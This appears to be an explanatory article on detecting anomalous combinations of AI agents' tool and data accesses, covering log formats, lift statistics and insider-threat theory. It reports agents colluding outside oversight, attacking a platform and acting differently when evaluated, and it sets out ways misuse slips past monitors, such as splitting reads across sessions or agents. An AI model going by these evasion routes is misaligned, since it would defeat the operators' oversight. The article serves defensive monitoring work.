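# Monitoring AI agents' tool and data access for anomalous combinations

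## Agents, permissions and behavioural baselines

Anomaly monitoring of AI agents is a computer security practice in which software records what an agent reads and does, compares each new task with that record, and alerts a person when the two differ by enough. Most of the methods come from the older practice of monitoring employees for misuse of access that their employer gave them. Combinations of accesses are hard to detect in both practices, because an organisation may have good reasons to allow each of two accesses but no reason to expect both in the same task, and a check that looks at one access at a time will pass both.

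An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and reading data. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program treats some of that text as requests, such as a search of a customer database. The program runs each request and adds the result to what the model reads next, and the model then writes another request or a final answer. A tool call is one such request, with its arguments and its result. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, official guidance written with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and their Canadian, New Zealand and British counterparts. The guidance counts memory and planning workflows among an agent's parts, and notes that some agents start further agents, called sub-agents, for pieces of a job. An agent can work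 with nobody present, because the operator can define a trigger that starts it, such as the arrival of a support ticket.

An agent's access depends on its credentials. An administrator may give it its own account with its own permissions, or the agent may work through the account of whichever user asked for help. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving each agent a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys, an entry in a registry and only the permissions that its approved tasks require (the principle of least privilege). They also warn that organisations often grant too much access at the design stage, and give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking. If a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date.

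Even carefully granted permissions have to cover every task an agent might receive, so it doesn't need most of them for any one task.

### Permitted access and expected access

Each access raises three questions: who acted, whether the permissions allowed it, and whether anyone should have expected it from this agent in this task. Authentication identifies who acted by checking keys and passwords, but it can't distinguish an agent from someone using its stolen key. Authorisation compares the request with a list of permissions, which can't show whether the act was to be expected. Gary Barlet, a chief technology officer at the security vendor Illumio, draws the same line in FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, where he separates whether an identity can reach a resource from whether its activity makes sense in context. His article also recommends the kind of product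 his company sells, but the distinction doesn't depend on that recommendation.

A company's support agent might have permission to read payroll records, so that it can answer employees' questions about their payslips, and to email external addresses, so that it can arrange laptop repairs with an outside firm. If it reads forty payroll records and then emails an address outside the company within a single task, it passes authentication and authorisation checks because its identity and both permissions are genuine. Yet no task the agent receives requires both permissions. A person can see this from knowing what payslips and laptop repairs are, but a monitoring program needs a record of earlier tasks, in which payroll reads lead to a reply to the employee who asked and external emails follow repair tickets.

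A rule could also work for this pair. Security teams have long written rules that keep certain duties apart, and the May guidance recommends them for agents, with clear boundaries between roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". When somebody can foresee a dangerous pair, a rule takes less effort than statistics and is more certain. But the number of possible combinations soon outgrows any list that people can write, so a record of normal behaviour is mainly useful for combinations that nobody thought to forbid.

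The guidance contains two hypothetical scenarios of what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In one, an agent that installs software patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. In the other, an attacker takes over a minor tool in a procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's broad privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. The resulting log entries carry the trusted agent's name and look legitimate, which delays detection.

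Unexpected behaviour can still be harmless. In *Security Experts Discuss CISA’s Insider Threat Guide Updates* (Alger, 2026), Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, gives the example of an employee who downloads fifty files and may be preparing a weekend presentation or stealing them. A behavioural record can show that fifty downloads are unusual for this person, but more context is needed to tell whether they are harmless. The record also won't reveal a theft that looks like an ordinary day's work.

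### The insider-threat tradition

Researchers on insider threat have asked the question about expected behaviour for decades. Insider threat is harm done by someone, or something, that already has legitimate access. In *Insight into Insiders and IT*, Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues (2018) surveyed 214 works, selected from an initial 322, and found no single definition of an insider. Most definitions describe a person, as does CISA's *Defining Insider Threats*, which refers to "his or her authorized access". A 2005 definition by the computer scientist Matt Bishop, which Homoliak and colleagues quote, covers AI agents as written because it describes a trusted entity with the power to violate a rule in a security policy.

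Some research on insider threats divides malicious insiders into masqueraders, who use someone else's identity, and traitors, who misuse their own legitimate access. Both have rough counterparts among agents. An attacker using an agent's stolen key is a masquerader. The closest thing to a traitor is an agent that runs under its own identity but does something its operator never wanted, either because it pursues its goal by an unintended route or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. "Traitor" is a poor word for the injected agent, which is more like an employee tricked by a caller. All of these cases may look the same in the log, and a behaviour monitor can raise an alert without first determining intent.

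User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is the commercial form of the idea. This security software learns what is normal for each user and machine and flags departures. It covers "entities" as well as users because servers and service accounts also have regular patterns of behaviour, so in principle it extends naturally to agents. Whether the methods work as well on agents needs to be tested. Anomaly detection is only one of several approaches. Homoliak and colleagues cite an earlier review that sorted insider-threat detection into nine classes, including decoys, role-based access control and the analysis of psychological factors.

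### What CISA's 2026 guide says about agents

CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, first issued in 2020, on 9 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists artificial intelligence, remote work and difficult staff departures among the new subjects. The AI material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive employees, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), and does not treat AI agents as a source of insider risk. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026) describes the same scope and reproduces the guide's list of what a good programme does. Controlling and tracking access to limit deliberate and accidental harm, one item on the list, would suit agents as well as people, but the item on working directly with individuals who may be moving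 towards harmful behaviour would suit only people.

Vendors have been quick to point to the gap. Rex Booth of SailPoint and Morey Haber of BeyondTrust both told Alger that AI agents now count as insiders. Their companies sell identity-security products, and neither man offered data on incidents caused by agents, so their claims concern the market for those products as much as the risk. Barlet's article presents the guide as a response to an environment that includes agents, but press accounts of the guide's contents do not support that reading. He also cites a more useful figure from a US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency bulletin, which reported that 44% of surveyed organisations had minimal or no visibility into what their AI agents were doing.

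CISA covers agents in other documents. CISA (2026) announced the joint guidance on 1 May. According to that guidance, an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat that uses its legitimate access to extract data while appearing to function normally. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October CISA joined the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency in listing ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. The security and personnel staff who run insider-threat programmes must therefore probably look outside their own handbook for advice on agents.

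### The basic terms

An access log is the time-ordered record of an agent's tool calls and data reads. A session is the part of that log covering one task, and it is the usual unit for counting combinations. In the payroll example, the session runs from when the request arrives to the agent's last action on it.

A baseline is a statistical description of normal access. It can describe one agent's past, a role or a peer group. An agent's role is the job its operator assigns to it, defined in practice by its instructions, tools, data permissions and model version. A peer group is a set of agents with the same purpose or role, whose behaviour is used for comparison. The choice of baseline affects which behaviour looks anomalous. If a support agent has read payroll records for external emails since its first day, the habit will look normal against its own history, and only a comparison with other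 support agents will reveal it.

An anomaly score measures how far an access or a session departs from the baseline. In a simple version, an access that has probability *p* of appearing in a session, according to the baseline, scores −log₂ *p*. An access that appears in half of all sessions scores 1, and one that appears in one session in a thousand scores about 10. An access that has never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite score, so working systems reserve a little probability for new accesses. Someone then has to choose the score that triggers an alert.

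### Odd alone, odd in context, odd together

A point anomaly is a single access that is unusual regardless of context. If the support agent opens the company's source-code repository, and no support agent has done so before, that log entry alone is enough to raise the anomaly score. Point anomalies are the easiest kind to detect, and tighter permissions would often have prevented them.

A contextual anomaly is an access that is normal in general but unusual in its circumstances. For example, the support agent routinely reads payroll data when an employee has asked about a payslip, but the same read during a ticket about a broken printer is odd. To detect this, a monitor needs the type of ticket, the person who asked and perhaps the number of records, as well as a list of the resources the agent touched.

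In a collective anomaly, each access looks normal both alone and in its context, but the combination is unusual. The payroll read followed by the external email is an example. Suppose the employee's ticket mentions both a payslip and a laptop repair, so each access fits the request. The pair may still never have appeared in an earlier session. How much that matters depends on how common each access is by itself.

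The distinction between collective and contextual anomalies is partly a matter of labelling, since an analyst could treat the payroll read as the context of the email. In practice, a monitor can score a point anomaly as soon as the log entry arrives, but to detect a collective anomaly it has to examine the session's entries together. If one agent reads the payroll records and passes them to another that sends the email, neither agent's log contains the combination.

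### How agents differ from employees

Much of what makes an employee's behaviour suspicious has no equivalent for an agent. Monitoring of people relies on the time of day, and a login at three in the morning stands out because people sleep. Agents start whenever they are triggered, and they don't tire. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) makes the latter point about agents used by defenders, but it applies to any agent. The time of an access therefore carries little information unless the trigger itself is tied to office hours. Agents also have no history of resentment, resignation or disciplinary action, so monitoring them lacks the psychological and organisational evidence that insider-threat researchers combine with technical data.

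The May guidance warns that agents' processes can move faster than humans can monitor them, so malicious behaviour may go unnoticed. A security team has several chances to stop an employee who copies records by hand over a week, but an agent might finish the same work before anyone opens the alert.

Ciocarlie and colleagues point out that an operator can clone a working agent and run the copies in parallel at minimal extra cost. Unlike employees, five hundred agents at one company may well have identical training and instructions, so their sessions could supply a baseline far sooner than one person's work history could. But the copies also share faults, so a bad instruction that reaches all of them shifts the whole group's behaviour at once, and comparing the agents with one another then reveals nothing unusual.

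Those copies will not always behave the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note that the same prompt can lead to different actions, because of randomness in the model or differences in what it has just read. A baseline for agents therefore has to allow for harmless variation. They add that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A baseline that developers collect in testing could therefore be less accurate once the agent is deployed.

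Many agents are also short-lived. A sub-agent may exist for only one sub-task, so it has no history of its own, and the monitor must compare it with its role or its peers instead. Delegation makes monitoring harder because operators cannot always see the chain from a user's request through one agent to the next, and some tools act outside the monitoring system's boundary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations in July to consider alerts for "anomalous or unauthorised behaviour" along with logs of actions and outcomes. Alerts about anomalous combinations depend on those logs, especially on whether they link a sub-agent's actions to the task that started it.

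## What an agent's access log records

Suppose an employee asks the support agent why last month's pay was short. The agent calls a tool such as *payroll.read* with the arguments employee 4417 and September. The runtime, which is the program around the model, attaches a credential and sends the request to the payroll service, often through a gateway shared by many agents. The service checks the permission and returns the payslip. The runtime, the gateway or the payroll service could have written the log entry for this call.

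The runtime, the payroll service and a gateway would log different things. The runtime has the ticket and the agent's earlier steps, but it records what the agent asked for, which may not match what the service did. The payroll service has the exact rows it returned, but may identify the caller only by a shared account's key. A gateway captures requests and responses but misses tools that run on the agent's own machine, and agents can bypass it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney of the monitoring vendor Datadog report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the company found internal agents sending requests straight to model providers instead of through a gateway.

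In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) want the tool or service to record each call where it takes effect, because they do not trust the agent's own report. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, lets agents with little or no verified identity write their own records. It recommends an independent recorder for all other agents, since an agent could omit or misreport its own actions.

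A monitor can block a call only if it gets a record before the call runs, but only a later record can include the result. For systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, *Agent Audit Trail* requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent and expects a second one afterwards. A monitor that reads such a log has to pair the two records, or it will count each of these actions twice.

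### The fields a monitor needs

| Field | Entry for the payroll call | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Support agent 7, version 3.2 | Choosing the right baseline |
| User | The employee who opened the ticket | Telling a person's own payslip from a colleague's |
| Tool | *payroll.read* | Finding which tools occur together |
| Arguments | Employee 4417, September | Telling an internal email address from an external one |
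| Data touched and its sensitivity | One payslip, confidential | Separating a payslip from a list of public holidays |
| Result | Success, one row | Noticing refused attempts and very large returns |
| Time | 10:42:07 | Measuring speed and putting records in order |
| Position in session | Session 88, step 3 | Grouping the accesses that belong to one task |

An access log can easily lose the user's identity. If an agent opens customer data with an engineer's token, the call may not show the receiving service whether the engineer or the agent made the request. Levine and colleagues therefore want the trace to record who started the work, which agent requested the action, and which account the receiving service authenticated.

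A monitor usually has to get data sensitivity from a source other than the call, such as a catalogue that labels each file. In the audit log for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an entry lists each resource that Copilot accessed, with the action, whether it succeeded and the resource's sensitivity label. Microsoft says the log also records the user who started the interaction and the agents involved. Where no labels exist, a monitor can scan the content for sensitive data such as card numbers, but then it needs access to the content.

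Arguments and results may be missing as well. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the messages that carry tool arguments and results opt-in. If an operator never turns them on, the log can show model calls and token counts but not whose payslip the agent opened.

### When the log keeps only the final call

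Application logs often keep less than this. They may record an agent's last request to an outside service but not the prompt, retrieved document or tool result that led to it, as Levine and colleagues found with Datadog's own agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz write that traditional logs typically contain only execution events such as "payment executed", with no clear link to what the user wanted or who approved it.

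In the payroll example, the final call is the email. A log that keeps only this call contains one permitted message from a support agent to an outside address, and an ordinary laptop repair would produce the same kind of record. The log omits the forty payroll reads, so a monitor can't detect the combination. If a sentence hidden in an attachment told the agent to collect the records, the log omits that too, and an investigator can't tell whether the agent was injected or a dishonest employee instructed it directly.

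A log of everything the model reads and writes would still have gaps. Levine and colleagues describe a malicious add-on for the coding agent Claude Code, which Datadog's researchers found in the wild and reproduced in a controlled test. The add-on contained commands that sent a login token to an attacker, and the runtime executed them while preparing the text for the model. The model then read the text and refused to continue, but the token was already exposed. A log of the model's inputs and outputs would show only the refusal, so an access log also needs to record the runtime's own actions.

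### The AEBA event format

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format specifically for behavioural monitoring, as a counterpart to UEBA for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is not a standard. The task force's listing for version 00 (15 April 2026) shows Sharif as the only author and no working stream behind the draft. The latest version, 01 (26 August 2026), expires on 27 February 2027 and seeks only "informational" status. It still lacks an appendix that should define how to write a baseline record, and it reports no tests on real agents.

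An AEBA event has ten mandatory fields. Three record the format version, a unique event ID and a timestamp in whole seconds. Two identify the agent and the runtime it ran in. A type and a category classify the event. The eight categories include tool calls, payments, delegation to other agents and changes to the deployed software. The payload holds the details. In the draft's example of a payment, these are the tool's name, its arguments, the duration and the outcome. The last two fields, a sequence number and a hash, protect the log.

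The sequence number rises with each event from the same agent, so if event 14,823 is followed by 14,825, somebody has lost or deleted one. The hash is a short digest computed from the previous event:

prevHash(*n*) = SHA-256(event *n* − 1)

Each event in the log includes a SHA-256 hash of the previous event. SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any part of its input changes. If an intruder edits event 14,823 to hide a payroll read, that event no longer matches the hash stored in event 14,824. Correcting the hash changes event 14,824, which then no longer matches the hash in event 14,825, so the intruder has to rewrite every later event.

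Signatures make the log harder to rewrite. The agent or its runtime signs a string containing the time, the sequence number, both identities and a hash of the whole event, and a collector rejects anything with a missing or invalid signature. This stops an outsider from inserting invented events. The runtime's identity and the timestamp protect against replay, in which an attacker copies genuine events and submits them again elsewhere or later. Collectors reject events that name the wrong runtime, and analysers reject events whose timestamps are off by more than 300 seconds. The draft also requires a nonce, a value used only once, for the same purpose, but its list of mandatory fields omits one. The event's unique ID could probably serve this purpose.

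These measures don't guarantee that the records are true. A compromised runtime can sign a false event as easily as a real one, and a thief with the agent's key can produce a valid chain, which leaves unusual behaviour as the only clue. If someone deletes the newest events, no gap appears until another event arrives. Two copies of an agent that share an identity would both write an event number 14,824, so each copy needs its own identity.

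The larger problem for detecting unusual combinations is that none of the ten fields records the user, the session or the sensitivity of the data. An operator can add all three to the payload, but two companies that follow the draft may do so differently or not at all. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* requires the session and the agent's version. However, it also replaces tool arguments and results with hashes, so a monitor could tell that the agent sent an email but not whether the address was outside the company.

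### From events to features

Statistical methods work on numbers, so a monitor has to turn a session's events into a fixed list of numbers, called features. The simplest features count the calls to each tool. The suspicious session in the payroll example becomes *ticket.read* 1, *payroll.read* 40, *email.send* 1, and 0 for every other tool. To study only which tools were used together, the monitor can replace each count with a yes or no, but then one payroll read looks the same as forty.

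The number of distinct resources helps distinguish sessions with the same number of reads. Forty reads of one payslip suggest that the agent kept retrying after an error, whereas forty reads of forty people's payslips suggest that it was collecting them. A monitor can measure sensitivity by the highest label in the session or by the number of confidential items. It also matters how finely the monitor divides sensitive data into categories. Levine and colleagues built a detection that linked a suspicious prompt to sensitive tool output in the same session. They limited it to credentials and selected personal data because ordinary email addresses turned up in routine work.

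Order matters because an email can't leak a payslip the agent hasn't read yet. A monitor can count how often one tool directly follows another. For 30 tools, there are 900 possible ordered pairs, most of which don't occur in any one session. But an agent may do a lot of harmless work between reading the payslip and sending the email. In another draft event format from 2026, Pei notes that a full record of an agent's task may run to hundreds of steps, with the relevant ones sparse and far from the final failure. A feature such as "payroll read at any point before an external email" still detects this sequence, though it doesn't record how long the gap was.

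The minimum set of features in Sharif's AEBA draft includes the rate of events, the mix of categories, the number of different tools per unit of time, the computing cost per task and, where relevant, the agent's usual hours and peer group. It also includes how concentrated the agent's payments are, for which the draft suggests the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each recipient's share. An agent that pays four suppliers equally scores 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and one that pays a single supplier scores 1.

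In the draft's hypothetical example, a shopping agent normally produces 8 events a minute, of which 40% are payments, mostly of around $40. An injected prompt makes it attempt 15 payments of $5,000 in half a minute, to a new recipient and through a payment system it seldom uses. Nearly every feature changes sharply, but even one of those payments would have looked odd. If the support agent instead read one payslip and sent one external email, both events would fall into the category "tool", both tools would be familiar, and the event rate would hardly change. To detect that combination, an operator has to add features for pairs of events, which the draft permits.

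### Calls, sessions, days and chains

Someone has to decide which events to group together before computing any features. Looking at each call separately can't show combinations. Grouping calls by session shows the payroll read and the email together, but only if the agent did both in one task. An agent with a memory can save the payslips during one ticket and email them during another, so that each session looks normal.

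Counting by agent and day would group those two tickets together, but also with everything else the agent did that day. Suppose the agent handles 200 tickets a day, one in ten needs a payroll read, one in twenty needs an external email, and no legitimate ticket needs both. The log will still contain both kinds of access on more than 99.9% of days, so the combination will look ordinary. A longer unit captures slower misuse, but also includes more unrelated work that makes the misuse harder to spot. It therefore makes sense to compute features for several units, or to extend a session only where the log shows that data passed from one task to the next.

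Some agents don't have sessions with clear ends. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a procurement agent that manages orders over days or weeks. An operator could split its log by purchase order or into fixed time periods, but a split in the wrong place can separate a read from the transfer that follows it.

When agents delegate work, the read and the email may be in different agents' logs, so the natural unit to examine is the whole chain of agents working on a request. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving every record a trace ID, shared by all the work from one request, and a parent ID, which points to the event that caused the recorded one. Their sample record also names the acting agent, the user it acts for and the agents in between. *Agent Audit Trail* similarly gives parallel branches separate sessions and requires the parent's log to name each child session.

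AEBA includes signed delegation events and forbids a child agent from having wider permissions than its parent. That rule doesn't help here, because the parent had permission for both the read and the email. The trace ID works only if every service passes it on. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their records for auditors who reconstruct events afterwards, and leave real-time use out of scope. A monitor that relies on these records may have to wait for several services to supply them before it can detect the read and the email together.

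Agents can also cooperate without delegating tasks to one another, in which case the log has no delegation to record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators used both the shared messages and about 1,300 transcripts of single agents, because one agent's transcript shows little of the group effort. Where no trace ID links the agents, a monitor can still join their records through the things they share, such as a file that one agent writes and another reads.

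### Sensitive data in the log

A log detailed enough for all this is worth stealing. If it stores tool results in full, it holds a second copy of the forty payslips, which a different set of people can read. Sharif's draft requires operators to minimize personal data in AEBA events, encrypt the stored events, limit how long they keep them, and control and record access to them. The draft also treats baselines as confidential, since a summary of what an agent normally does can reveal how its users behave.

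Hashed or tokenised identifiers are preferable wherever the monitor only has to match records that concern the same thing. Consistent tokens preserve much of the information used in combination statistics. If employee 4417 always appears as the same token, the monitor can still count distinct people and detect that two sessions touched the same record. Tokens hide what the original value meant, so the logging program should record useful facts, such as "external address" or "confidential", before it replaces the value. Plain hashes protect short values badly, because someone who knows that employee numbers have four digits can hash all 10,000 and look for the match. A hash made with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

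Deletion conflicts with the hash chain. The AEBA draft requires operators to support erasure where the law demands it, and notes that this may partly compromise the chain's integrity. *Agent Audit Trail* replaces the deleted record with a placeholder containing the old record's hash, so that a later check can accept the break. Retention limits also restrict monitoring. Microsoft keeps its Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default, so a baseline can't cover a longer period unless the operator saves summaries separately.

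The identifiers that join records also raise a privacy problem. When a trace ID is sent to another company, that company can learn roughly how large the workflow was and which agents took part. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to correlate the records, or encrypting the shared identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. A monitor looking for combinations across agents needs to correlate the records, so only encryption suits it, and the operator has to give it the key.

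## Why permitted accesses can form an unusual combination

A monitor with records of enough sessions can estimate how often two accesses would occur together by chance and compare that with how often they actually do. Suppose the company's support agents have completed 10,000 sessions, reading payroll records in 2,000 and emailing an outside address in 3,000. Both accesses are routine, so neither gets a high anomaly score on its own.

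### Lift

Two accesses are independent if the presence of one in a session makes the other neither more nor less likely. The probability of finding both is then the product of their separate probabilities. Lift compares the observed figure with that product:

lift(*a*, *b*) = P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))

In the example, P(*a*) is 0.2 and P(*b*) is 0.3, so if the accesses were independent, both would occur in about 6% of sessions, or 600 sessions. Random variation would seldom change that number by more than a few dozen. If the log contains only three such sessions, P(*a*, *b*) is 0.0003 and the lift is 0.0003 / 0.06 = 0.005. The pair then occurs 200 times less often than it would under independence, although neither access is rare. A lift of 1 means the accesses are independent, and a lift above 1 means they tend to occur together, like reading a ticket and replying to it.

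Lift also isolates the part of an anomaly score that comes from the combination. On the −log₂ scale, the payroll read scores 2.32 and the email scores 1.74. If the two were independent, the pair would score their sum, 4.06. It actually scores 11.70, and the difference, 7.64, is −log₂ of the lift.

Joint probability alone would not distinguish this pair from a harmless one. Suppose one tool fills in parental-leave forms, another calculates leave pay, and both appear in the same three sessions and no others. That pair also has a probability of 0.0003 and a score of 11.70, but its lift is above 3,000 because the tools are rarely needed and serve the same task.

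*Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets* (Das and Schneider, 2007) addressed this problem for records whose fields hold categories instead of quantities. Ranking records by their overall likelihood tends to pick those that simply contain a rare value. Das and Schneider instead compared each record with the marginal distributions of subsets of its attributes, meaning how common those parts are by themselves. For two attributes, this amounts to comparing P(*a*, *b*) with P(*a*) × P(*b*). They reported better performance on both real and partly artificial datasets. None of the data came from AI agents, whose sessions vary in length and often repeat the same call.

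Several odd sessions may have one cause. Das, Schneider and Neill, in *Anomaly Pattern Detection in Categorical Datasets*, assume that some process produces the anomalies and affects only part of the data. They first score individual records and then look for patterns that contain many anomalous ones. Three sessions with the payroll pair probably share a cause if they occur in one afternoon and all come from tickets with the same attachment, whereas three spread over a year might be coincidences.

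### Too many combinations to count

The payroll pair is an easy case because it appeared in only three sessions when 600 were expected. Most combinations offer much less evidence. A company with 200 resources has 19,900 possible pairs and 1,313,400 possible triples. If each session touches eight resources, it contains 56 triples, so 10,000 sessions contain at most 560,000 different triples. More than half of the possible triples would be missing from the log even if none ever repeated. Routine work repeats the same triples constantly, so the missing share is actually much higher.

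A count of zero is therefore often weak evidence that a combination is anomalous. If two resources each appear in 100 of the 10,000 sessions, independently of each other, the expected number of sessions with both is one, and there is about a 37% chance of seeing none. A monitor that flagged every new combination would flag ordinary work every day.

In *Automatic Construction of Anomaly Detectors from Graphical Models*, Ferragut, Darmon and colleagues count the ways an analyst can ask whether a variable is anomalous given any subset of the others. With *n* variables, there are *n* × 2^(*n*−1) such questions, which comes to 32 for four variables and about 16 billion for thirty tools. Computing all the answers would take too long, and no log has enough data to make them reliable. Even a tiny error rate per question would produce more false alarms than analysts could handle.

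### Smoothing and grouping

Smoothing reduces the influence of small counts by mixing them with a prior guess. A simple version adds the same constant *k* to the observed and expected numbers of sessions:

smoothed lift = (observed + *k*) / (expected + *k*)

With *k* = 5, the three kinds of pair come out very differently:

| Pair | Expected | Observed | Lift | Smoothed lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
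| Payroll read and external email | 600 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Two accesses found in 100 sessions each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Leave form and leave pay | 0.0009 | 3 | 3,333 | 1.6 |

The payroll pair is still extreme. The other two move close to 1 because the log contains too little evidence about them. Someone has to choose *k*, and with a larger *k*, a pair needs more evidence to stand out.

Grouping resources reduces the number of combinations. If the company sorts its 200 resources into 20 categories, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples remain, and most of the pairs will have usable counts. Categories also prevent needless alerts when no agent has opened a resource before but its category is familiar, as with October's payroll file. Ferragut and colleagues give a similar example of an event that almost always happens at 7:15 or 7:17 and one day happens at 7:16. A model that treats time as a quantity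 scores this as typical, whereas one that treats each minute as a separate category would probably flag it.

Broad categories lose information, though. If "human resources data" covers both payslips and the list of public holidays, every holiday query followed by an external email makes the dangerous combination, a payslip query followed by an external email, look more normal.

### Models of the whole session

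A more ambitious remedy is to model the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every possible combination of accesses. A complete table for 200 resources, each either used or not, would need 2²⁰⁰ − 1 probabilities. A Bayesian network needs far fewer because it records which variables depend directly on which others, and treats the remaining relationships as consequences. The variables that *x* depends on directly are its parents, and the probability of a whole session is a product:

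P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ)

If each resource has at most two parents, the network needs no more than four probabilities per resource, or 800 altogether.

In the payroll example, both accesses could depend on ticket type. Suppose 20% of tickets concern pay, 30% concern repairs, and the rest need neither access. The agent reads payroll records for nearly every pay ticket and sends an external email for nearly every repair ticket. It also sends an external email in 0.075% of pay tickets and reads payroll records in 0.05% of repair tickets. The probability of both accesses is then about 0.2 × 0.00075 + 0.3 × 0.0005 = 0.0003, which matches the three sessions in the log. Within each ticket type the accesses are independent, so ticket type explains all of the low lift.

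A ticket that mentions both a payslip and a broken laptop would make the pair of accesses reasonable. But it fits neither ticket type in the network, so the session gets a low probability even though the agent did as asked. An operator can remove this false alarm by adding a type for mixed tickets, but an attacker who can submit tickets could then use a mixed one to hide a theft.

Ferragut and colleagues note that people usually choose the structure of such a model by hand and then learn its probabilities from data. They train one model and derive many detectors from it instead of training each separately. Each detector scores a particular conditional probability, so an alert can include the improbable access, the circumstances that made it improbable and what would have been more typical. They demonstrated the method on connections entering Oak Ridge National Laboratory, using a topic model,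 which represents each record as a mixture of learned themes. They expect analysts to find many of the detectors uninteresting.

A joint model still has the problem that Das and Schneider found. If a monitor ranks sessions by their joint probability, a session that uses several rare but harmless tools can rank as more unusual than the payroll pair. The monitor has to compare the probability of the combination with the probabilities of its parts, whether it estimates these probabilities with a network or from direct counts.

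### Sets and sequences

Lift, as defined here, treats a session as a set and ignores the order of events. In two of the three unusual sessions, the agent might have emailed the repair firm before it opened any payslip, which would leave only one session to investigate. The topic model that Ferragut and colleagues use also ignores order.

Tracking the order of accesses makes the shortage of data worse. Three different resources can occur in six orders, so the 1,313,400 triples become 7,880,400 sequences. A Markov chain needs less data because it estimates only the probability of each access given the one before it, but it can miss a payroll read and an email separated by harmless calls. A monitor can instead track order only for the few accesses where order affects the harm and treat the rest as an unordered set.

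### Rare and harmful

Low lift often has an ordinary explanation. If a company has an old search tool and a new one, its agents may use each in 4,000 of 10,000 sessions but almost never use both, because either does the job. If the two choices were independent, about 1,600 sessions would include both tools, so the lift is close to zero. Yet an agent that tries the second tool after the first fails has done nothing wrong. Similarly, an annual audit might require an agent to read payroll records and email an outside accountant, which is rare but proper.

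Harmful combinations can also be common. If someone misconfigures the support agent so that it sends a copy of every payslip to an outside address, that pair of accesses soon has a high lift. Ferragut and colleagues call it a hypothesis that atypical events are more likely to be of interest, and the hypothesis is weakest in cases like these. A monitor can restrict its search to pairs in which one access is sensitive and the other could cause damage, but someone has to decide which accesses those are. Database security researchers have worked on that decision since at least the 1980s.

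### The aggregation problem

The aggregation problem arises when a collection of data needs more protection than any item in it. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues reviewed the research on this problem for the US National Computer Security Center in the 1990s (*NCSC Technical Report*) and treated insiders as the primary threat.

Individually harmless items can form a sensitive combination in two ways. In data association, the sensitive fact is a link between different items. A list of employees' names may be harmless, and so may a list of salaries, but the link between a name and a salary is private. In cardinal aggregation, a large number of items of the same kind is sensitive. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's telephone book, whose entries are unclassified individually but classified together. Network faults are another example. An attacker learns little from one or two failed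 circuits, but may learn from a full list that the network temporarily depends on a single connection.

Database designers can control data association by labelling the data involved. Cardinal aggregation is much harder to control because nobody can easily say how many items are too many. Ashby and colleagues report this difficulty for a list of US Army organisations, and add that some researchers consider cardinal aggregation policies fundamentally unsound. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) argues that an organisation should specify the secrets it wants to protect and then control how much of each it discloses.

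The support agent reading forty payslips is a case of cardinal aggregation. Lift calculated on yes-or-no features can't detect it. A limit of ten payslips per session would catch it, but ten is arbitrary, and an agent could stay under the limit by reading nine in each of five sessions.

### The Chinese Wall

Some dangerous combinations depend on what a person has already read. A financial analyst who knows one oil company's plans may advise a bank, but must not see the plans of a rival oil company. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a formal rule. Each company's items form a dataset, and competing companies' datasets belong to the same conflict-of-interest class. A person may open an item only if they have already opened something from the same company's dataset or have opened nothing from that item's class.

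A new analyst can open files on Bank A, Oil Company A or Oil Company B. Once she opens a file on Oil Company A, she can still open Bank A's files, but the system blocks Oil Company B's. If she had started with Oil Company B, the system would block Oil Company A's files instead. The system therefore needs a table of who has opened what, and must update it after every access.

A fixed list of permissions has no such table. Brewer and Nash compare the wall with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme in which labels on people and files determine access. Administrators could imitate the wall by assigning each analyst a compatible set of companies in advance, but the analysts would lose their free choice of companies. If an analyst fell ill, the labels wouldn't show whether her replacement had already read a competitor's files.

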